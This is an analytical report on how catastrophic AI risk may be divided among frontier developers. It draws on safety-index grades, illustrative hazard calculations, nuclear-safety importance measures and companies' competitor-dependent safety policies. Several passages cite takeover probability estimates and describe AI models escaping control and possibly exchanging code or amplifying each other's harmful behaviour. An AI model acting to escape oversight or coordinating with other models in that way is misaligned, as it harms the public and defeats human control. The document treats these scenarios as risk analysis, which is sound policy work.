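For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Each of the seven reviewers graded the domains they knew best and weighted the indicators as they saw fit. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains. The table shows the overall scores, the grades for existential safety (preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), and SaferAI's scores for companies that have published a safety plan:

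| Company | Overall score (0 to 4.3) | Existential safety | SaferAI score for published plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | F | 21% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | No plan |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | No plan |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No plan |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No plan |

The overall scores measure practices and disclosure rather than hazard. The indicators include watermarking, user privacy and whether the company answered the Institute's survey, but a company could do well on all three and still lose control of a model. The Institute also could not assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

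The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. Careful companies may also be more open, or not answering may lower a company's score. xAI failed to answer for the first time since the first edition, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Some of that fall may reflect missing information, though the reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

SaferAI's scores are narrower. Stelling and colleagues took each published plan at face value and compared it with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The twelve scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for the Canadian company Cohere, with a median of 18%. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that was scored. The Emirati company G42, whose plan SaferAI had helped to write, came third with 24%. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a forum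 essay from mid-2026 by the head of an AI policy think tank, quotes a SaferAI rating of 35% for Anthropic, still the highest.

A written plan is weak evidence of what a company will do. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI committed to sharing its evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. A company may also take precautions that it never describes in public.

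The raters disagree about some companies too. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another rater, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that their study gives higher scores for explicit commitments, and that Google DeepMind's plan relies more on wording that lets the company decide later. If these percentages measured safety, the two companies would be about equally safe by the first rating, and Google DeepMind would be four times as safe as Meta by the second. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the field as a whole lacks a stable scientific consensus.

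Tests of how models behave come closer to measuring hazard than grades for documents do. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models act as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. This suggests hazards may differ considerably among equally capable models, particularly because developers can't recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

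The grades, though flawed, are evidence against the idea of one dangerous company among safe ones. In the outlier industry, developer A has 85% of the hazard only because the other four developers are very safe. No real company's grades suggest that it is that safe. The best grade for existential safety is a D+, and reviewers called even the more constructive efforts "entirely inadequate". A company that combined the best commitments from all twelve plans in SaferAI's study would score only 51%.

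This evidence is more useful for judging future systems than present ones. A company with a D+ may pose very little risk today if its models can't yet cause a catastrophe, so its hazard could be as small as those of developers B to E. But the low grades make it hard to argue that most companies are ready for much more capable models.

### Turning grades into hazards

To see how concentrated the risk might be, we can assume that each extra point on the overall score divides a company's hazard by a fixed number. This mapping is invented, and it ignores differences in capability, which could easily make one of the high scorers the riskiest developer.

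If the number is two, a company with a score of s has a hazard proportional to 2^(−s). That gives 0.80 for Mistral and 0.16 for Anthropic. The nine values add up to 4.26, so Mistral's share is 0.80/4.26, or about 19%. If all nine companies were equally hazardous, each would have 11%. The table repeats the calculation for steeper mappings (all the results are illustrations):

| Each extra point divides hazard by | Lowest scorer's hazard as a multiple of the highest scorer's | Lowest scorer's share | Share of the three companies with failing overall grades |
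|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 19% | 51% |
| 10 | 214 | 34% | 76% |
| 76 | about 24,000 | 50% | 90% |

Mistral, the lowest scorer, would account for half of the total hazard only if it were about 24,000 times as hazardous as the highest scorer. Its share grows slowly as the mapping from scores to hazard gets steeper, because several other companies have nearly the same score. DeepSeek is only 0.14 points ahead of Mistral, and xAI 0.32. A steeper mapping makes the top companies' hazard almost negligible, but the rest is still split between Mistral and the others near the bottom.

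These scores therefore give little support to the claim that a single company accounts for most of the risk. They better support the claim that a few companies do, since the three with failing grades have at least half of the hazard in every row, though even this support depends on leaving out capability.

The result also depends on which grades go into the calculation. Six companies have an F for existential safety, so if they were all assigned the same hazard, none could have more than a sixth of the total, however steep the mapping. But an F covers a wide range, so letter grades can't show whether one of the six is far worse than the rest. The three failing overall scores run from 0.33 to 0.65, and the six companies may differ at least as much in their preparations for very advanced AI.

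A single average can also hide differences. If one safeguard provided most of the protection against a catastrophe, two companies with the same overall score could have very different hazards because only one of them had that safeguard.

### How much difference caution makes

The steepness of the mapping depends on how much a developer can reduce its risk by being careful. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* recounts tentative estimates that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published in 2025. They give the probability of an AI takeover at different levels of effort by the whole world.

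Greenblatt's Plan D is roughly today's world, in which perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. Greenblatt estimated the risk of takeover at about 45% under Plan D and about 7% under Plan A, in which a strong international agreement with real enforcement slows AI development. Greenblatt has since revised these estimates and now expects a smaller reduction in risk.

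In terms of hazard, the original figures are 0.60 and 0.073, a ratio of about eight. Suppose, for illustration, that one developer has a 45% risk and all the others have the same lower risk:

| Risk of each other developer | Ratio of hazards | Riskiest developer's share, five developers | Riskiest developer's share, nine developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 8.2 | 67% | 51% |
| 20% | 2.7 | 40% | 25% |
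| 30% | 1.7 | 30% | 17% |

With the full gap between the two plans, the careless developer would have a majority of the risk in an industry of five and a bare majority in an industry of nine. If extra care reduced the other developers' risk only to 20%, the careless developer would not have a majority in either industry. Even in the most unequal case with five developers, the total risk would be 59%, well above the riskiest developer's 45%.

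The gap in risk between real companies could be narrower than the gap between the plans. Much of the benefit of Plan A comes from the extra time an international slowdown would provide, which one careful company can't get on its own. All the existing companies also operate in something like Plan D. But a company may be more careless than the typical company in Plan D. If xAI really has no meaningful safety team, ten people working on safety would be an improvement.

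Another estimate comes from a survey in which Saeri and colleagues asked experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds. Between rounds, the experts could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. They considered one future in which companies and governments carried on as they were, and another in which companies and governments adopted pragmatic safety measures. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

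The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% under business as usual and still above 10% with the safety measures, so the measures would reduce the hazard by a factor of less than 2.3. If one developer out of five carried on as usual while the other four adopted the measures, and their hazards differed by the same factor, that one developer would account for less than 37% of the total hazard.

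Like Greenblatt's estimates, this survey was about AI as a whole. A loss of $100 billion is also a much lower threshold than an irreversible loss of control. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies. The estimates could also be too low for a specific danger that one neglected precaution would have prevented.

Still, both sources suggest that ordinary differences in caution change hazard by a factor of two to eight. Developer A in the outlier industry has 22 times the hazard of each competitor, so such differences alone would probably not produce a gap that large. It would take a big difference in capability or in the number of dangerous systems, or a developer with almost no safeguards.

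Greenblatt's range can also replace the made-up steepness in the earlier test. If Mistral had 8.2 times Anthropic's hazard, each grade point would divide hazard by about 2.5, and Mistral's share would be about 21%. No one knows whether the gap between the best and worst grades corresponds to the gap between Plan A and Plan D.

### Methane leaks and malpractice claims

In some fields where people have measured the harm, a small minority of sources causes much of it. *Methane Leaks from Natural Gas Systems Follow Extreme Distributions* (Brandt, Heath and Cooley, 2016) analysed about 15,000 measurements from 18 earlier studies and found that the largest 5% of leaks typically released more than half of the leaked gas.

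Medical malpractice in the United States is also concentrated. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert et al., 2016) found that, over ten years, the roughly 1% of physicians with at least two paid claims accounted for 32% of all paid claims. Some physicians would have had two through bad luck alone, but if every physician had been equally likely to incur a claim, those with two or more would have accounted for only about 7% of the total. Most of the concentration therefore seems to reflect real differences between physicians, such as in specialty or quality of care.

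The pattern among thousands of leaks is only weak evidence that one AI company causes most of the risk, because a group as small as ten may not follow it. If the largest 5% of leaks release exactly half of the gas, they are on average 19 times as large as the rest. Ten leaks picked at random have a 60% chance of including none of these large leaks. If the ten include one large leak and nine smaller ones, each of average size for its group, the large one releases about two-thirds of their gas.

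The same population can therefore produce groups that resemble the outlier industry and groups that resemble the even one.

Frontier developers may also be more alike than ten randomly chosen leaks or physicians, because only companies with enormous sums of money and scarce technical staff can train a frontier model. Harms are easier to observe in the other two fields, where an inspector can measure a leak directly and a court or insurer records a payment. A year without a catastrophe provides little evidence about an AI company's hazard.

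### Why the worst-ranked developer is probably less extreme than it looks

When estimates of developers' risk are noisy, the estimate for the developer ranked riskiest is likely to be too high. This form of selection error arises because a developer can rank riskiest by being dangerous, by being rated too harshly, or both.

Random errors in the estimates can make one developer look like an outlier when none is. Suppose nine developers have exactly the same hazard, and the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve on a log scale, with one standard deviation multiplying or dividing the hazard by three. The highest estimate will typically be about five times the true hazard. That developer will typically seem to have about 37% of the total hazard, when its true share is 11%.

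The usual correction is to move each estimate towards the average, and to move it further when the estimates are noisier. The average overall score in the Summer 2026 index is 1.27. If half of the variation between companies were noise, the best guess for Mistral would be halfway between its score and the average, or 0.80 instead of 0.33. Applying the same correction to all nine companies would reduce Mistral's hazard share under the tenfold mapping from 34% to about 24%. (The half is invented, like the mapping.)

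Earlier editions give some idea of how noisy the scores actually are. DeepSeek came last with 0.37 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). In the December edition, *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), DeepSeek rose to 1.02 and Alibaba Cloud came last with 0.98. By the summer of 2026, DeepSeek had fallen to 0.47 and Mistral was last. A different company came last in each of the three editions, but the Institute also added companies and indicators between editions, and DeepSeek's practices may really have changed.

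The top of the ranking is much steadier, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind first, second and third in both summer editions. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.94 across the seven companies that appear in both. Random noise in the grading therefore seems modest overall.

However, grades can be consistent across editions and still be wrong about hazard. The same institute relied on similar public evidence each time, so every year it could overrate a company that hides serious problems and underrate one that takes good precautions but doesn't disclose them. The largest error probably comes from converting grades to hazards, and comparing editions can't reveal that error.

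Selection error is a reason to doubt that the company ranked worst is as dangerous as it seems, but not to think that all companies are about equally dangerous. The riskiest developer may be ranked better than others or missing from the ranking. For example, SaferAI's twelve companies don't include Mistral or DeepSeek because neither has published a plan to rate.

Suppose one of nine developers has a true hazard ten times that of each of the others, which gives it 56% of the total. With the same random errors as before, it would receive the highest estimate only about 72% of the time. In the other 28% of cases, the highest estimate would go to a developer with less than 6% of the total hazard.

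## Deciding whose risk to reduce first

Where a regulator or charity with limited money should start depends on how much each possible improvement would lower the total risk, which varies with the rule for combining the developers' risks. Even a correct ranking of developers by risk is not enough to decide where to start.

### What a reduction is worth under each rule

Under the weakest-link rule, the total equals the highest individual risk, so only the riskiest developer can lower it. Each percentage point that developer cuts lowers the total by the same amount until its risk matches the second-riskiest developer's, after which further cuts have no effect. If developer A in the even industry cuts its risk from 8% to 4%, the total falls only to 5%, because that is the second-highest risk.

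Under the summed-hazard rule, every improvement counts. One developer's failure changes the outcome only if no other developer fails, so a cut in its probability lowers the total by

the cut × the chance that no other developer fails.

In the outlier industry, the chance that B, C, D and E all avoid failure is 96%, so each point that A cuts lowers the total by 0.96 points. A point cut by B lowers it by only 0.78, because A may cause the catastrophe anyway. In the even industry, the figures are 0.81 for A and 0.79 for B. (All the figures for developers in this section are illustrations.)

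If we measure improvements in hazard, equal improvements lower the total risk by the same amount whichever developer makes them, because the total depends only on the sum of the hazards. In the outlier industry, removing 0.01 of hazard lowers the total by about 0.77 points. Cutting a developer's probability by one point lowers the total more at A because it removes more hazard there. Going from 20% to 19% removes 0.0124 of hazard, while going from 1% to zero removes 0.0101.

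Under the first-arrival rule, a cut in a developer's risk lowers the total by the cut times that developer's chance of being first. The table compares two programmes, one that halves A's risk and one that halves the risk of each of the other four. It shows how many percentage points each takes off the total, assuming equal chances of arriving first in the last row:

| Rule | Outlier: halve A | Outlier: halve the other four | Even: halve A | Even: halve the other four |
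|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 10.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Summed hazard | 9.6 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| First arrival | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

In the outlier industry, halving A's risk is the better programme under all three rules. When hazards add, even eliminating the other four developers' risks would lower the total by only 3.2 points. A could achieve the same reduction by cutting its own risk from 20% to 16.7%.

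In the even industry, the choice depends on the rule for combining the developers' risks. When hazards add, halving the risks of the other four developers reduces total risk two and a half times as much as halving A's. But that takes improvements at four companies, and halving the risk of one of them reduces the total by only 2.0 points. Under the summed-hazard rule, a programme that can halve only one developer's risk always reduces total risk most by choosing the riskiest developer.

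A regulator might instead require A to match the standard its competitors already meet. In the outlier industry, that would cut A's risk to 1% and the total from 23.2% to 4.9%. In the even industry, it would cut A's risk to 5% and the total only from 25.1% to 22.6%. A minimum standard set at ordinary practice therefore removes most of the risk if there is an outlier, but does little if ordinary practice is itself dangerous.

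The regulator may also be wrong about which developer is the riskiest. In the earlier example of nine developers, where one had ten times the hazard of each of the others, noisy estimates ranked the right developer first 72% of the time. On average, the top-ranked developer then has 7.5 times the hazard of an ordinary developer, and the other eight have 1.3 times. Starting with the top-ranked developer is still the best choice when hazards add. A mistake also matters less than it would under the weakest-link rule, where improving the wrong developer achieves nothing.

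### Careful work beside a reckless competitor

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future, suggests that larger risks are disproportionately more important than smaller ones. If there are two independent risks, one of 90% and one of 10%, the total risk is 91%. Removing the smaller risk lowers the total by one percentage point, to 90%, while removing the larger lowers it by 81 points, to 10%. Removing the larger risk is therefore 81 times as valuable, although that risk is only nine times as likely.

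Removing the smaller risk matters more once someone has removed the larger one. It then lowers the total from 10% to zero, a reduction of ten percentage points instead of one. Removing both risks lowers the total by 91 points in either order, but each removal accounts for more of that reduction if it comes second.

Positive correlation between the risks strengthens the effect. If the two risks never occurred together, removing the smaller would cut the total risk by ten percentage points and removing the larger would cut it by 90, in line with their probabilities. If the smaller occurred only when the larger did, removing it alone would not cut the total at all. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes on the book, quotes Ord as expecting "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks". But Ord also notes that the effect almost vanishes when all the risks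 are small and independent. With risks of 2% and 1%, removing the larger is about 2.02 times as valuable as removing the smaller.

When hazards add, a reckless competitor reduces the value of a careful developer's work by a fraction equal to the competitor's own probability of causing the catastrophe. If that probability is 20%, the work keeps four-fifths of its value. At 90%, it keeps only a tenth, and the argument that careful developers' efforts are pointless beside a reckless one is nearly right for as long as the competitor stays that dangerous.

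In the outlier industry, B would lower the total by 0.78 points if it eliminated its risk. Even if A posed no risk, the reduction would be only 0.97 points. B's contribution is small mainly because B has just one point of risk to remove, and A's recklessness makes little difference. A developer with a 5% risk has more to remove, so it couldn't argue that its contribution is small for the same reason.

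The reckless competitor may also become safer or shut down. Suppose there is an even chance that a government will shut down the developer with the 90% risk before it does any harm. Eliminating the careful developer's 10% risk would then reduce the total risk by one percentage point if the government fails to act and ten if it succeeds, or 5.5 on average. Safety research can take years, so a careful developer that waited for the government to act might have no safety measures ready when its own risk became the largest.

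### Importance measures from nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have a similar problem when they decide which of a plant's many parts deserve the most attention. They use importance measures, which describe how much the plant's total risk depends on one part. Applied to AI developers, four of them are:

- Birnbaum importance: the total risk if the developer were certain to cause the catastrophe, minus the total if it could not.
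- Fussell-Vesely importance: the probability of the scenarios in which the developer fails, divided by the total risk.
- Risk reduction worth: the current total divided by the total if the developer could not fail.
- Risk achievement worth: the total if the developer were certain to fail, divided by the current total.

For developer A in the outlier industry, the total would be 100% if A were certain to fail and 3.9% if A could not fail. Its Birnbaum importance is therefore 100% − 3.9%, or 0.96, which is also the value of each point that A cuts. Its Fussell-Vesely importance is 20/23.2, or 86%. Its risk reduction worth is 23.2/3.9, or 5.9, and its risk achievement worth is 100/23.2, or 4.3. The same calculations for the other developers give:

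| Measure | Outlier: A | Outlier: each other developer | Even: A | Even: each other developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Fussell-Vesely | 86% | 4% | 32% | 20% |
| Risk reduction worth | 5.9 | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| Risk achievement worth | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In the outlier industry, A is only slightly more important than B by Birnbaum importance, but twenty times as important by Fussell-Vesely importance. Birnbaum importance measures the value of removing one percentage point of a developer's risk, while Fussell-Vesely importance also depends on how large that risk is now.

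*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defines risk reduction worth to help engineers choose which features to improve, and risk achievement worth to help them choose which features they most need to keep reliable. Under the summed-hazard rule, one developer's failure is enough to cause catastrophe, so every developer has the same risk achievement worth. Letting B's safeguards collapse would be as disastrous as letting A's collapse, even though improving B's would reduce the total risk much less.

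If the catastrophe required at least two developers to lose control, risk achievement worth in the outlier industry would be about 5 for A and 27 for each of the others. A is already fairly likely to fail, so making its failure certain would raise the total risk less than doing the same for a careful developer.

Rausand warns in *System Reliability Theory* that authors don't always define these measures consistently. Some analysts, for example, calculate a developer's contribution as the fraction by which the total risk would fall if that developer could not fail. A's contribution is then 83% instead of 86% in the outlier industry, and 26% instead of 32% in the even one. The hazard share is between the two figures in both industries.

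Cut-off values are also somewhat arbitrary. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the head of the US nuclear regulator, gives an example in which a part counts as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.5% and its risk achievement worth is above 2. Every developer in both industries would exceed both cut-offs, including those with a risk of 1%. The cut-offs are for plants with many parts, so they can't be used to decide which of five AI companies to improve first.

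The letter also warns that parts that matter little individually may matter as a group. In the even industry, eliminating B's risk alone would lower the total by 3.9 points, compared with 6.5 for A. Eliminating the risks of B, C, D and E together would lower it by 17.1 points. A regulator considering developers one at a time would put A first and might never notice that the other four together pose most of the danger.

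The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards prefers to calculate how each decision would change the total risk, and regards importance measures as a substitute when that is difficult. With five developers, the direct calculation is easy once the estimates exist, so importance measures are mainly useful for checking which kind of importance someone means.

### What the money can buy

None of these measures includes the cost of an improvement. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) includes it by considering how to divide a fixed budget among several independent risks. The paper assumes that each dollar spent on a risk raises the chance of surviving it by a fixed amount, called its addressability. The chance of surviving all the risks is the product of the separate chances, so the next dollar should go where it raises a chance by the largest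 proportion. That is the risk with the lowest ratio of survival chance to addressability.

When the chances of survival are low, a small improvement on the worse risk can help more than a much larger improvement on the other. Elga and colleagues give the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% by five points, to 9%, gives a 9% × 40%, or 3.6%, chance of surviving both. Raising the 40% by forty points, to 80%, gives a 4% × 80%, or 3.2%, chance.

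For developers with lower risks, the cost of reducing risk matters much more than its current level. In the outlier industry, A has an 80% chance of avoiding failure and B has a 99% chance. The money should go to A unless removing a percentage point of risk costs over 24% more there than at B.

That conclusion depends on a given amount of money removing a fixed number of percentage points of risk. If it instead removes a fixed fraction of a developer's risk, the advantage of spending on A is far larger, because halving A's risk lowers the total about 25 times as much as halving B's. The second assumption is probably closer to the truth for many precautions. For example, a better method for detecting dangerous behaviour might catch half of the problems at any company that used it. Under either assumption, B has only one percentage point of risk to remove.

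How hard it is to reduce the riskiest developer's risk also depends on why it is the riskiest. If it has neglected basic precautions, its risk may be the easiest to reduce, because it can copy the precautions its competitors have already worked out. If it is the riskiest because it has the most capable model, it may already have taken every easy precaution, and reducing its risk further could require new research or slower development.

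Funders and regulators may also be unable to influence the riskiest developer. A charity can't make a company accept its help, and a regulator may have little authority over a company in another country. The European Union, for example, has authority over the French company Mistral that an American agency lacks, so the best target for one regulator may be a company that another can't regulate.

Suppose a funder has $10 million. Depending on what that buys, the average reduction in the total, in percentage points, would be:

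| What $10 million buys | Outlier industry | Even industry |
|---|---|---|
| Halving A's risk, if A is certain to cooperate | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| Halving A's risk, if A has a 10% chance of cooperating | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Halving the risk of one other developer | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Halving the risk of all four other developers | 1.6 | 8.2 |

In the outlier industry, A is the best choice if it is certain to cooperate. If A has only a 10% chance of cooperating, and the same money would halve the risk from each of the other four developers, the money is better spent on them. The two options are equal when A's chance is about 16%, so spending on A can be the better choice even when A is unlikely to cooperate.

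In the even industry, if $10 million is enough for only one company, A is again the best choice, provided it is certain to cooperate. If the money would halve the risks of all four other companies, they are the better choice even if A is certain to cooperate.

Another option is research that every developer can use. If a new safety method removed a tenth of each developer's hazard, it would lower the total by 2.1 points in the outlier industry and 2.2 in the even one. If A refused to adopt it, the reduction would be only 0.3 points in the outlier industry but 1.6 in the even one. When one developer accounts for most of the risk, a method is valuable mainly if that developer will adopt it, so making it cheaper or easier to use may be worth some loss of effectiveness.

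When nobody knows which risks are easiest to reduce, Ord suggests giving each one resources in proportion to its share of the total risk. For AI developers, this rule fits if raising spending on any developer by 1% removes the same small percentage of its hazard. Moving money between developers then stops helping once spending on each is proportional to its remaining hazard. Developer A would get roughly 85% of the money in the outlier industry and 29% in the even one.

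The proportions apply to everyone's combined spending, so a small funder should look for the developer that receives too little from others rather than divide its own budget in those proportions. If A already received 95% of all the money in the outlier industry, the next dollar should go to one of the other four developers.

### Mistakes people make when choosing

People often choose badly in problems like these, though experiments differ on the direction of the error. *The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022) describes a prize that requires two independent events, with chances of 20% and 40%. The chance of winning is 8%. Raising the 20% to 35% or the 40% to 70% would increase it to 14%, so the two improvements are equally good.

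Participants preferred to improve the less likely event, even when raising the 40% to 74% would have given a slightly better overall chance of 14.8%. Lewis and colleagues found the same tendency to concentrate on the biggest obstacle across nine experiments with 3,653 people, including a sample of managers. People may find the slogan about the least careful AI developer convincing partly for this reason.

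Elga and colleagues found the opposite error. They asked 783 people to divide an imaginary $100 million among three risks so as to minimise the chance that any disaster occurred. Participants rightly gave more to the risks that money could reduce most easily, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. Lewis and colleagues' participants considered improvements to one event or the other, which draws attention to the worse one, while being able to divide a budget encourages people to give everyone something. Neither set of experiments tested this explanation or was about AI companies.

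Better information didn't help much in either case. In a second experiment, Elga and colleagues showed some participants how many times larger each chance of survival would become if they spent the whole budget on it, but those participants did no better. They recommend showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with the overall risk it would leave. That might not be enough, since Lewis and colleagues' participants still favoured improving the weaker event when they could see the resulting overall chance of success.

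Someone funding work to make AI development safer could misdirect their money by misjudging how risk is distributed among companies. If five companies pose similar risks, concentrating on the worst one would neglect the four that together pose most of the danger. If one company poses most of the risk, dividing the money equally would spend four-fifths of it on the four that pose little.

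## Setting safety policy when other developers are riskier

A regulator can choose which developer's risk to reduce, but a developer directly controls only its own. If a competitor might cause the catastrophe anyway, a careful developer has to decide how much its own precautions are still worth. Several companies address this in their safety policies, and some let a competitor's behaviour affect how careful they will be.

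### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Anthropic describes the previous version as a commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. The new policy separates measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to take alone.

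For AI that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff, for example, the recommended standard is a strong argument that nobody could use the model to cause a catastrophe, not even the company's own chief executive or a team backed by a powerful state. Anthropic's own plan is less demanding. It includes ambitious security research projects, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert.

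Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing its policy. Tests of dangerous capabilities were too ambiguous to make a strong case for action by other companies and governments. The political climate was against regulation. The strictest measures might be impossible for one company to carry out, since a RAND report had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

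Anthropic also argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. Whether that is right depends on how the developers' risks combine. The table shows the total risk before and after developer B, one of the safer developers in each invented industry, stops work for good. The last row gives all the remaining developers an equal chance of arriving first. (All figures for the invented industries are again illustrations.)

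| Rule | Outlier: before | Outlier: after | Even: before | Even: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 20% | 20% | 8% | 8% |
| Summed hazard | 23.2% | 22.4% | 25.1% | 21.1% |
| First arrival | 4.8% | 5.8% | 5.6% | 5.8% |

Under the first-arrival rule, Anthropic is right, because B's departure makes A more likely to be first. When hazards add, B's departure lowers the total hazard unless it makes the other developers more dangerous. Anthropic suggests this could happen because responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The total would rise if B's departure increased the other developers' hazards by more than about 4% in the outlier industry, or more than about 22% in the even industry.

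The argument is therefore much stronger for a very safe developer among dangerous ones than for one of several similar developers. Anthropic's D+ grade for existential safety is hardly evidence that its risk is as low as developer B's in the outlier industry. Any company could make the same argument about itself, and each has a commercial reason to believe it.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

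Anthropic has also made three commitments that depend on what its competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could replace its research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
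- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay development if necessary.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these commitments requires a delay when a highly capable competitor has weak safeguards, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. The commitment to match competitors applies only if all of them have strong safeguards, so a single competitor without them suspends it. If each competitor independently had a 90% chance of demonstrating strong safeguards, there would be a 66% chance that the commitment applied with four competitors and a 43% chance with eight. The least careful developer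 can therefore affect how careful the others promise to be, even if it causes little of the total risk.

Other companies have had similar clauses. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered their competitors' models in some way. Four of them had these terms in October 2025:

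| Company | How a competitor's model could matter |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | It could lower its safeguards after rigorously confirming that another developer had a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. |
| Google DeepMind | It could adjust its security if its model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. |
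| Meta | It treated a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without that particular model. |
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. |

Anthropic's earlier commitment to act regardless of competitors therefore already had an exception. In its first policy, from 2023, the exception applied only in an extreme emergency, when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the exception in 2024.

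Companies often revise these documents, so the terms may have changed. Google DeepMind, for example, added a sentence in February 2025 that made its adoption of some measures depend on other companies, and removed it in September.

Meta's definition has an odd consequence if we read it literally. If two companies released equally dangerous models, neither model would be critical, because the catastrophe could still happen with the other one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice.

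### When matching weaker safeguards raises the total

According to Williams and colleagues, a company can safely match a competitor's weaker safeguards only after establishing that the competitor's model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards really are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

All three are difficult. Companies may exaggerate their models' abilities and keep some safeguards confidential, so a competitor can look more dangerous than it is. Even a company's own models are hard to assess. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold requiring stronger protections.

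If the danger is misuse, the total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the least protected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely, because models with different strengths can do more harm in combination.

Suppose developers B to E in the outlier industry all lower their protection against misuse to A's level, so that an attack has a 20% chance of success with any of the five models. How much the total risk rises depends on how the attacker picks a model. If the attacker always picks the least protected one, the total stays at 20%, because they would have used A's model anyway. If the attacker has an 80% chance of picking A's model and otherwise uses one of the others, the total rises from 16.2% to 20%. If the attacker picks at random, it rises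 from 4.8% to 20%.

For accidents and loss of control, matching a riskier competitor nearly always raises the total risk. Williams and colleagues point out that more people are exposed to unsafe products when a second company sells one, and that if two models each have a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes could be about 2%. Escaped models might also exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour.

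OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the other developer would do little to limit total risk here. If B in the outlier industry let its accident risk rise from 1% to 19%, it would still be safer than A, but total risk would rise from 23.2% to 37.1%. OpenAI's requirement that overall risk must not rise meaningfully would prevent this, provided that the company judged the increase correctly.

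A company that lowers its safeguards may also face legal trouble. Williams and colleagues compare it to a mine owner in a case where someone has worked at five asbestos mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner could say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable. European rules are less clear. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let companies compare their security with that of openly available models, but Williams and colleagues are unsure whether it allows similar comparisons for other safety measures.

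### The dispute over marginal risk

These clauses all rely on the idea of marginal risk, which has sensible uses. Williams and colleagues note that marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk, and that if several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add fairly little danger. But those laboratories are strictly regulated. An aviation regulator would probably not accept weaker safety measures from one airline because a competitor had killed more passengers.

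Critics object that every developer can use marginal reasoning to excuse itself, truthfully saying that it adds little risk even when the total is high. Suppose five developers each have an independent 45% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 95%, but each developer adds only about 4 percentage points, because one of the others would probably cause a catastrophe anyway.

The problem is worse when the developers' risks have a common cause. In the earlier example, five developers each have a 10% risk from the same flaw, so the total risk is 10% even though each developer's marginal risk is zero.

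Some critics concede that overlapping and correlated failures make a developer's marginal risk smaller than a simple division of the total would suggest. That point is relevant to a company deciding alone, if it is sure its competitors won't change, but not to a group of companies deciding together or a government that can regulate them all, because they could remove a risk that no company can remove by itself.

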